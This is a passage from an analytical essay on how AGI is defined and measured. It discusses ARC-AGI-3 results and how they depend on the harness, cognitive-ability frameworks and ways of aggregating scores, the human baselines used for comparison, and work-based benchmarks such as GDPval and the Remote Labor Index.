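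| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | Adapted harness | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | 81.2% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model (competition winner) | ARC-AGI-2 | Runs offline | 91.25% |

### Machines and people, move for move

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on the games and did not select them for skill at puzzles. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the players who finished, so the comparison is with a typical successful player and leaves out everyone who gave up. In the adapted setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

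The leading models tend either to misunderstand a game completely or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected that even a machine that could finish the games would need many more moves than a person, as brute-force programs do. Astra kept notes in a kind of algebra it invented as it played, recording where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

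ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Astra met the efficiency requirement on these games, if efficiency is measured by the number of actions taken. But the games cover only a tiny sample of the skills a human can acquire.

### Does the score belong to the model or the system?

The same model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. The harnesses differ mainly in memory. Under the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

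OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but scored badly on games that ordinary people can finish. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that Sol's score tripled when OpenAI turned on the same two memory features, without any change to the model. Sol then completed all six levels of one game in which none of the leading models on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

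Memory mattered more than how long the model thought. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% on the standard harness with reasoning set to the maximum, and the standard run cost more.

The sceptical reading in the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* seems only half right. The adapted harness contains no information about the games, so the model still had to discover every rule and goal. It also isn't obvious why a fair test of a machine should wipe its memory between moves, since nobody tests people that way.

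However, a harness can also supply the answers. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a weaker model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, that scored 96.42 on the public games using manuals that an agent using GPT-5.6 had written. In Chollet's terms, the manuals are priors, and they make the weaker model more skilled without making it more intelligent. Memory, by contrast, is part of what makes a learner good at learning. When judging a high score, it is therefore more useful to ask whether any part of the system already contained knowledge of the tasks than to ask which piece of software solved them.

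Some cases fall in between. In a third setup, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it built a route finder, then a combat solver, then a program to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize counts that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such tools. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, using an openly available model on a single graphics card. Its agents tested guesses about each game and saved both confirmed and rejected rules in files. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

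The score therefore measures the whole system, which is also what Burnell and colleagues recommend testing. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. ARC Prize now labels the two kinds of result and reports them separately.

### Practice and computing power

If a company trains its model on enough similar puzzles, a high score may reflect only the amount of training, which Chollet wanted to rule out, and not how efficiently the model learns. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this has happened with the first two versions, deliberately or not. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, and part of the Foundation's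 evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers by their official ARC colours while solving one. The prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, so the model must have learned them in training.

This is a serious problem for the scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2. The tests control how many examples a solver gets within a puzzle, but not how much it practised beforehand. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good test should be impossible to practise for and should avoid tasks for which people can generate new data at will, but his own puzzles turned out not to meet that standard.

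In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on little more than the roughly 1,000 original puzzles. It scored 44% on the first version of the benchmark and 7% on the second. Vakde argues that the benchmark is still far from solved if systems are judged by how much they can learn from that little data.

The objection has less force against ARC-AGI-3. Its designers rejected a game as too similar to another if a single program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The scores that count also come from games that are not public. But GPT-6 Astra came six months after the launch, which is long enough for a company to train a model on thousands of home-made games with hidden rules. Some of the improvement since March may come from such practice, but some clearly doesn't, since Sol's score tripled with no new training. The human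 players had prior experience too, as many of them had presumably been playing video games for years.

Another complaint is that machines succeed by using excessive computing power on each puzzle. Each GPT-6 Astra run cost $17,000 to $50,000. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses, and estimates that the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

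Chollet's formula leaves out computing power, although he suggested that others might add it, along with time, energy and risk. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost and treats efficiency as part of intelligence. Astra needs fewer actions than people but almost certainly uses far more energy, so whether a machine learns "as efficiently as a human" depends on which resource you measure.

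Using more computing power greatly affects the cost of machine thinking, but it reduces the test's validity less than practice does. Computing power can help a system learn more from what it has observed, but in a game with unknown rules, the system still has to take an action to make each observation.

### Where Chollet stands now

Chollet speculated in 2019 that a system that solved ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He added that this might prove completely wrong, as earlier hopes about chess had. The Foundation's paper on ARC-AGI-3, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, is more cautious. It says reasoning models have some fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but only in fields where they already have enough knowledge and can get exact feedback on their answers. It says machines that adapt efficiently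 enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" are "still well outside our reach".

ARC Prize's article on GPT-6 Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls the model "meaningful progress towards generalization" and says that ARC Prize is not claiming it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most of life lacks. ARC Prize had already warned at the launch in March that a full score would not prove AGI, so it isn't changing its standard now.

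ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, may be harder to defend than the earlier versions. It is supposed to test for what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. The case for the earlier versions was that they were "easy for humans, hard for AI", in the words of *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so a low score pointed to something that ordinary people could do and machines could not. Most people never come up with a paradigm-shifting idea. If most people also do badly on the new tasks, a machine that fails them could still be an AGI by ARC Prize's own definition.

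## How are machines compared with people, ability by ability?

ARC-AGI tests how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, but a machine could handle them perfectly and still forget every conversation by the next day. Other researchers therefore compare machines with people on many abilities at once. They have to decide which abilities to include, which people to compare the machine with, and whether to combine the results into one score. Each decision can greatly change a machine's rating.

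### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues divided systems into narrow and general, and graded both on six levels of performance. They have since renamed Level 4, which was previously called "Virtuoso".

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | A calculator |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
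| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | DALL-E 2, an image generator |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold |

From Level 2 upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A program that writes English, for example, is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. A narrow system has to reach the level on its own task, while a general one has to reach it on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or noticing when to ask for help. A general system can be much better at some tasks than its level requires, so a Competent (Level 2) AGI might also play superhuman chess. Morris and colleagues think "Competent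 AGI" is probably closest to what most earlier definitions meant.

They did not supply a test, and they left open which tasks count and how many a system has to pass. They expected the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people are not good at everything either. Showing that a system is not an AGI is easier, because it only requires finding things that people can typically do and the system can't. They wanted testers to keep adding tasks until the remaining failures were too specialised to matter in practice.

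Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme has only two grades of generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, they argue that a forecast of a system's effects depends on how general the system is. Their own scale starts at G.0, for a system that can't do anything. A G.1 system, such as AlphaGo, has one speciality, and a G.2 system masters a group of related tasks, such as board games. G.3 covers several different domains, such as language, logic and creative work. G.4 covers most human cognitive domains, and G.5 covers all of them.

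This is an improvement, but the top half of the scale depends on counting domains, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not list. A system that handles language, logic and images might cover most of human cognition or a small part of it, depending on how finely we divide the rest.

### Ten abilities from psychology

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count a machine as AGI if it has at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they took their list of domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which they call the most empirically validated model of human cognition. Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, is a co-author.

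CHC theory comes from a century of giving people sets of short tests and looking at which results correlate. For example, people who can define many words also tend to know many facts, and people who are good at imagining a shape from another angle tend to be good at other visual puzzles. Researchers use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities that would explain such correlations. CHC theory arranges these abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze, at the bottom. Almost all the major IQ tests that psychologists give in person now follow this design.

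Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities and weighted each at 10%. The table shows their scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025, with one sample task for each ability.

| Ability (10 points each) | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
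| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Watch a film and answer a simple question about the plot | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what you discussed with someone yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
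| Visual processing | Decide which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A set of separate scores like this is called a cognitive profile, and a profile with both very high and very low scores is called jagged. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for remembering anything new after a conversation ended. Its performance was also uneven within retrieval, where it scored 4 out of 10. It produced ideas quickly but got no points for avoiding invented facts.

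These scores are out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website, and models have clearly improved since GPT-5. The research organisation Epoch AI's overall index of AI capability rose from 150 for GPT-5 to about 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but it can't show which of the ten abilities improved. On-the-spot reasoning almost certainly did, since it covers the kind of puzzle that ARC-AGI uses.

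Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that an AI system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that closing the rest of the gap will mostly take business-as-usual research and engineering.

Nobody knows what an educated person would score, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not publish scores for any people, so 57% cannot be read as "57% as capable as an educated person". The sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulphur tetrafluoride, which many graduates could not give. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree would not be enough.

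Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task and give examples instead of fixing a set of questions, and they let anyone test a system with the best material available at the time. This has an advantage over an ordinary benchmark, because companies can't train a model on the exact test. But the researchers acknowledge that two graders may give the same system different totals.

### Adding up the scores

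The total also depends on the weights. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which are largely what schools teach. Its total would fall to 47% if those three counted as one ability, making eight in all, and rise to 66% if each of the three counted double. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth and say that other weights could be reasonable.

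A more serious problem is that an average lets strength in one ability make up for total failure in another. Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that general intelligence should require adequate performance in every essential ability. In people, reasoning relies on working memory, so a severe weakness in working memory also affects reasoning.

Fourati uses a family of averages that punish unevenness to different degrees:

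M(p) = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n ]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the n scores, and the lower p is, the less a high score can offset a low one. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the scores' product. With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. For a system with scores of 100 and 25, these four methods give 62.5, 50, 40 and 25.

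GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage. Because zero times anything is zero, all the methods except the ordinary average give it a total of zero. Fourati also considered an imaginary successor that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. The totals below follow from the published scores.

| Method | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% | 60% |
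| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 49% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 30% |

The same modest improvement adds three points by one method and 54 by another. A plot of the geometric mean would show no progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then a sudden leap once a model could remember a few things.

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but only because he replaced the zero with one millionth of the full score. Otherwise the geometric mean would have been zero. The result depends heavily on the replacement value. One billionth would have given about 8%, and 1% would have given about 39%. His preferred measure averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. This measure is less sensitive to the replacement, since GPT-5 would still get about 22% with a true zero.

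Fourati's measure also penalizes a single weak ability very harshly. A machine with full marks for nine abilities and zero for the tenth would score about 36%, the same as a machine that scored 36% on everything. Few people would call these two equally close to AGI. He supports it by pointing out that 24% is closer than 57% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% to 18%. But the numbers are on unrelated scales, and the agreement was temporary, because systems have since scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, which does not test long-term memory.

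Another approach is to set a minimum for each ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores a system by its worst result in each family of tests, such as reasoning or memory, and requires every score to pass a threshold. Strong results therefore can't make up for weak ones. However, adding a test to a family can never raise its score and may lower it, so a system might lose its status because one researcher wrote a strange test.

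The same problem exists within each ability. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning includes full marks for deduction and zero for the card-sorting task. If a zero on any one part made the score for the whole ability zero, GPT-5 would have scored only in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics.

A strict rule gives the wrong result for some people. A mathematician deaf from birth would get zero for auditory processing, and so a geometric mean of zero, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Someone who could not form new memories would have a much more general problem. How much a zero matters depends on which ability it affects and on what the person or machine is trying to do, and a formula that treats the ten scores alike cannot account for this.

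Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their total score can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would, they say, have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability. This seems right, but to decide whether a system is an AGI, someone still has to judge which weaknesses are disqualifying.

### Does a workaround count?

GPT-5 could appear to remember things despite its score of zero. A model's context window is the amount of material it can consider at once, and users can fill a large one with old conversations or an entire codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a system uses a strength to compensate for a severe weakness. They also apply the term to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before answering instead of relying on what it learned in training.

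"A Definition of AGI" argues that a huge context window is a poor substitute for long-term memory because it takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't scale to work that requires weeks of accumulated experience. Looking up facts doesn't replace learning from private experience either. According to the paper, these workarounds create a "brittle illusion" of general ability and can mislead people about how soon AGI will arrive.

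But people often use workarounds. A doctor who checks a dose in a handbook is being careful, and nobody thinks her memory is worse for it. Morris and colleagues judge a system only by what it can do, and Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, apply this to memory. They point out that the division between short-term and long-term memory describes mechanisms in the human brain, which may not be relevant to machines. They propose testing only how well a system keeps track of information over time.

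Under a definition based on ability, a workaround that succeeds should count, provided the test is hard enough to show where it fails. An assistant that saves and searches notes may correctly report what you discussed yesterday, but the tester should ask again after three months and hundreds of other conversations. The tester should also check whether the assistant has got better at the job, because saving facts does not automatically produce skill. Hendrycks and colleagues' list already includes tasks of this kind, such as applying a user's corrections consistently without a reminder.

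The complaint about scale therefore matters more than the complaint about contortion. A test with month-long projects will show whether long contexts fail at that scale, and if they don't, it is hard to see what the machine lacks. Cost matters more to whether anyone would use the machine than to whether it has the ability.

A workaround can still ruin a test. Burnell and colleagues give the example of testing memory for historical events, where a system with internet access would only show that it can search. They want human participants to have the same tools as the machine. This makes the comparison fair, but if everyone searches, the test no longer measures memory in either group. The tester has to choose between measuring an ability on its own and measuring what a person or machine can do with tools.

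### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues published their own list in March 2026, because they thought that earlier tests missed parts of human cognition and lacked good comparisons with people. Eight of their ten faculties are basic:

- Perception and generation cover taking in information and producing speech, text or actions.
- Attention, learning, memory and reasoning have roughly their everyday meanings.
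- Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, for example knowing how likely one is to be wrong.
- Executive functions include planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Unlike the earlier list, this one has no separate entries for school subjects. Reading comes under perception and factual knowledge under memory, so none of the three areas where GPT-5 scored best in 2025 is a separate faculty here. Speed isn't on the list either, partly because it depends on hardware, though Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it throughout. Metacognition, attention and social cognition get much more space than before. Both groups of experts drew on research into the human mind and chose ten items, but different machines would do well on each list.

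The testing procedure is stricter than the one Hendrycks and colleagues use. Each task should isolate a particular ability, and testers should keep the questions private so that no system can train on them. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, the profile shows what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

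Burnell and colleagues do not combine the ten percentages into an overall score, but they still have to combine many tasks into one result for each faculty. They leave the method open but suggest item-response theory, a statistical method for estimating ability from which questions someone gets right, allowing for how hard each question is.

They also say that a system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. One above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

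Few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. But people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed bell curves, the figure would be about one person in eleven. A machine that fell just short of this standard could still be more of an all-rounder than most people.

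The framework is still a plan, and the profiles that Burnell and colleagues published describe hypothetical systems. The researchers also report large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, so existing benchmarks are poorly suited to finding any weaknesses today's systems have in these abilities.

### Which people?

The three schemes differ in which people they compare machines with. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues propose a broad sample of adults who finished school.

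Suppose that 2% of the adults in such a sample can translate between English and Portuguese, and that a machine translates better than 30% of them. The machine then beats 98.6% of the whole sample, because it also beats the 98% who can't translate. Compared with skilled adults, however, it is only at the 30th percentile, which is too low for Level 2.

Comparing machines with a broad sample of adults instead of only skilled ones makes much less difference for abilities that nearly every adult has, such as remembering this morning's conversation, because the two groups are then almost the same people. A broad sample therefore makes machines look better mainly on specialised knowledge, where language models are strongest, and leaves their failures at ordinary tasks just as visible.

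In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd prefers to compare machines with skilled people, since employers do not hire at random. This makes sense for judging whether a machine could do a job. But if each task has its own set of experts, a machine could be more versatile than anyone alive and still fall short of Competent AGI, because nobody is as good as the median skilled lawyer, translator, programmer and chemist at once. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to avoid this, and say that they are not measuring machines against the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people.

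Researchers can also easily slip from one comparison group to another. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. By their own rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw well, which most people can't.

The comparison also depends on whether people can use tools. Morris and colleagues note that to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, we should compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the driver it would replace. A comparison without tools may suit other purposes. Testing accountants without spreadsheets, for example, is a reasonable way to measure what people can work out in their heads, though it shows little about what accountants can do.

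So a claim that a machine has reached "human level" is incomplete without a description of the people it was compared with. None of these baselines is right for every purpose. A broad sample is appropriate for judging whether machines have the abilities that people in general have, and a sample of skilled adults for judging whether a machine could take over specialised work.

### Are human abilities the right parts for a machine?

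The tests in CHC theory were designed for people, and factor analysis finds how people differ from each other, which is not the same as finding the parts of a mind. Nearly every runner has two lungs, so the number of lungs explains none of the differences between their times, although nobody could run without lungs. Similarly, an ability that all adults have to the same degree would never show up as a factor. A machine might lack such an ability, and a list based on human differences would not include it.

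The correlations between human abilities may not hold in machines either. Someone who can solve calculus problems can almost always remember yesterday's lesson, so a psychologist who tests one ability learns something about the other. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories, a combination that rarely occurs in healthy people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies that found AI systems' scores on different abilities also rise together, but closely in line with the compute used to train them. This may only mean that bigger models are better at most things, and it does not show that their abilities are related in the way a person's are.

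DeepMind's researchers accept much of this. Morris and colleagues warned that psychological tests might not measure the same thing in a computer as in a person, and that researchers should check this before using them. Burnell and colleagues think some human faculties will probably be irrelevant to machines, and that machines will probably develop others that people lack. Language models already receive text directly as chunks of characters, without seeing or hearing it, and no human ability corresponds exactly to this. Receiving text in chunks helps explain why they could discuss a novel and still have trouble spelling.

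These tests still work as checklists despite the objection. If AGI means a machine that can do what people can do, a list of human abilities is the right place to start, however the machine works inside. A robot with wheels and a robot with legs can both be tested on crossing a room.

A machine's weakest ability seems to limit only the tasks that need it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, and they describe memory storage as perhaps the most significant bottleneck in current systems. That may be true for some tasks. Poor memory held GPT-5.6 Sol back in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it apparently did not stop the model from solving an open problem in mathematics.

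A checklist can also be incomplete. Todd guesses that even a score of 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities would be hard to turn into a test. He thought that in early 2026 AI systems were worse than almost everyone at tasks such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom and running a vending machine while somebody tries to cheat them. These tasks last for days and require memory, planning and social understanding together. A system might pass a short test of each ability and still fail to combine them.

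Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how strongly each faculty is connected to performance on practical tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise do not offer their score as a direct predictor of automation. Testing a machine on a job is a better way to learn whether it can do that job than measuring its separate abilities.

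## What does it mean to define AGI by the work it can do?

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test", which machines would pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably. Several later definitions, including OpenAI's, are also based on work. Two people can agree on the wording of such a definition, which sounds more concrete than a list of mental abilities, and still disagree about whether a machine qualifies, because there are several ways to count work.

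### Four definitions

Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, a list of job classifications. The sample in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* includes paralegal, computer programmer, marriage counsellor, dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. Since people do all of them, his answer was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" MIRI ranks Nilsson's test as more demanding than Goertzel's, in which a robot has to earn a university degree. That seems right, since students don't have to do manual jobs such as roofing to earn a degree.

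OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". "Highly autonomous" excludes tools that a person must operate, and "outperform" excludes systems that only match humans. "Most" means that a system could fail at almost half of this work and still qualify. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition but require only that a system match or outperform humans.

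In surveys, researchers use a stricter idea called high-level machine intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) defines it as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition replaces "most" with "every" and adds a cost condition.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their AGI as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", because their definition requires neither specialised professional know-how nor physical skill. They use "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, so well and so cheaply that human labour becomes economically obsolete. A machine could therefore be an AGI by their definition without replacing any plumbers.

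| | How much work? | How well? | Must it be cheaper? | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | The jobs people ordinarily do | Acceptably | Not stated | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than people | Not stated | Not stated |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Better than people | Yes | Yes |
| Replacement AI | Almost all tasks | Better than people | Yes | Yes |

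### Why count output?

People who define AGI by work mostly want to know what machines will do to the economy, and tests of mental ability are an indirect way to find out. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that tests designed for humans can give misleading results for machines. For example, a machine might pass the bar exam without the everyday skills that every human candidate has.

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman proposes replacing Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He would give the machine $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million on a retail website. It would have to design a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts.

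Job losses would show economists what AI can do only after a delay, because new technologies take time to spread. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, according to *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents a test, built at OpenAI, that is meant to measure what models can do before employers have adopted them.

### Sixty per cent or twenty-five?

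Suppose an office pays for five tasks that each take the same number of hours. Machine A outperforms people on the three cheap tasks, and Machine B outperforms people on the two expensive ones.

| Task | Pay | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing papers | $10 | Better | Worse |
| Typing up notes | $10 | Better | Worse |
| Booking meetings | $10 | Better | Worse |
| Drafting contracts | $40 | Worse | Better |
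| Negotiating deals | $50 | Worse | Better |
| **Share of hours** | | **60%** | **40%** |
| **Share of wages** | | **25%** | **75%** |

Only Machine A qualifies if "most" work means most hours, and only Machine B qualifies if it means most of the wage bill. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which measure to use. "Economically valuable" suggests money, but wages are an imperfect measure of value, and they leave out unpaid work such as looking after one's own children.

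Nilsson counted whole jobs, which can give a third answer. If each employee does all five tasks, Machine A can do 60% of each employee's work but can't do any employee's whole job.

Wages also change once a machine starts working. If Machine A does each of its tasks for $1, the office's bill falls from $120 to $93, and the machine accounts for only 3% of it. A lower price makes the machine's work look less valuable, so anyone who measures work in money should use the prices from before the machine arrived.

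### Today's tasks or tomorrow's?

The three clerks may then move to new tasks. José Hernández-Orallo's typical examples include setting goals for AI systems, monitoring them and preparing material to train them. If Machine A can't do the new tasks, the share of people's paid hours spent on work it can do drops from 60% to zero, even though its abilities haven't changed.

A fixed list of tasks avoids this, but a system with narrow abilities could still qualify. Most people in 1800 worked on the land, so a set of self-driving farm machines could outperform humans at most of the work done then, and nobody would call it an AGI.

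Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, think AI will be different from the electronic calculator, which took the job of human calculators but couldn't do the jobs they moved to next. They argue that an AI that could do all of today's remote work "without overfitting" would probably have general mental skills like ours, and could therefore take on new jobs as they appeared. Their argument depends mostly on the condition about overfitting, which means doing well on familiar examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones. A company with enough money could train a machine on each existing occupation in turn, which is how Chollet thinks developers buy skill. Testing the machine on an occupation it wasn't trained on would be more informative than testing it on another familiar one.

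### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and the mainly digital occupations in each that earn the most in total. This gave them 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, which take an expert about seven hours on average. The model gets a request, often with reference files, and has to produce something like a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Experts from the same occupation then compare the result with a professional's version without knowing which is which. (They could sometimes guess, since Elon Musk's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.)

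On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, Claude Opus 4.1 came first among the seven models tested and did at least as well as the professional 47.6% of the time. That figure overstates how close the model came to the charter's standard, which is to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", because it includes ties and covers only occupations that the researchers selected for being digital. Several generations of models have followed Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's score tables for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, have no GDPval result.

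The researchers also calculated whether using a model would save time. An expert asks the model for a draft, checks it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough:

Expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's time, R is the time an expert takes to review the draft, H is the time the expert would need to do the task alone, and w is the chance that the draft is good enough. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes, H was 404 minutes and w was 39%, which gives an expected total of about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced a draft 90 times as fast as the expert, but an expert who used it finished only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. With these averages, a model has to succeed about 28% of the time before it saves any time. GPT-4o succeeded only 12.5% of the time, so using it made the work slower.

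This calculation probably underestimates today's models, which succeed more often, and it ignores that a bad draft can be repaired. But it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts, or roughly 2% of all its drafts, to be catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. In some occupations, one such mistake could cost more than the model had saved.

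The tasks came with unusually clear instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. Much of professional work consists of finding out what a client needs, so tasks with such clear instructions leave out a large part of it.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, instead collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork who had already done them for money. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a voice recording turned into a 60-second cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. The average project took a person 28.9 hours, and the median price was $200. A machine's work passes if at least two of three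 evaluators think a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's.

The problem in the office example also occurs in practice. The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, but these were cheaper than average, so it would have earned $1,720 of the available $143,991, or 1.2%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both succeeded on 2.1%, but Grok would have earned $858 and Claude $1,280.

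The choice of tasks makes an even bigger difference. GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, although both tests are meant to measure real and economically valuable work. GDPval consists largely of office documents, which suit a language model. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include architecture, animation and product design, where the model has to operate specialised software and judge by eye whether the result is good. Either score alone would give a very wrong idea of how much work GPT-5 could do.

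Scores have since risen quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and these were still the latest results in July 2026. Part of the improvement comes from the new harness, which allows up to 24 hours per project and adds a second agent that criticises the first one's work. The budget has also grown, from the $30 per project listed in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best current system would probably score higher.

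A budget of $150 for a project with a median price of $200 shows why cost needs separate treatment. Mazeika and colleagues measure it with what they call autoflation, the fall in the price of the whole set of projects when the client always picks the cheapest worker who can do the job:

Autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H

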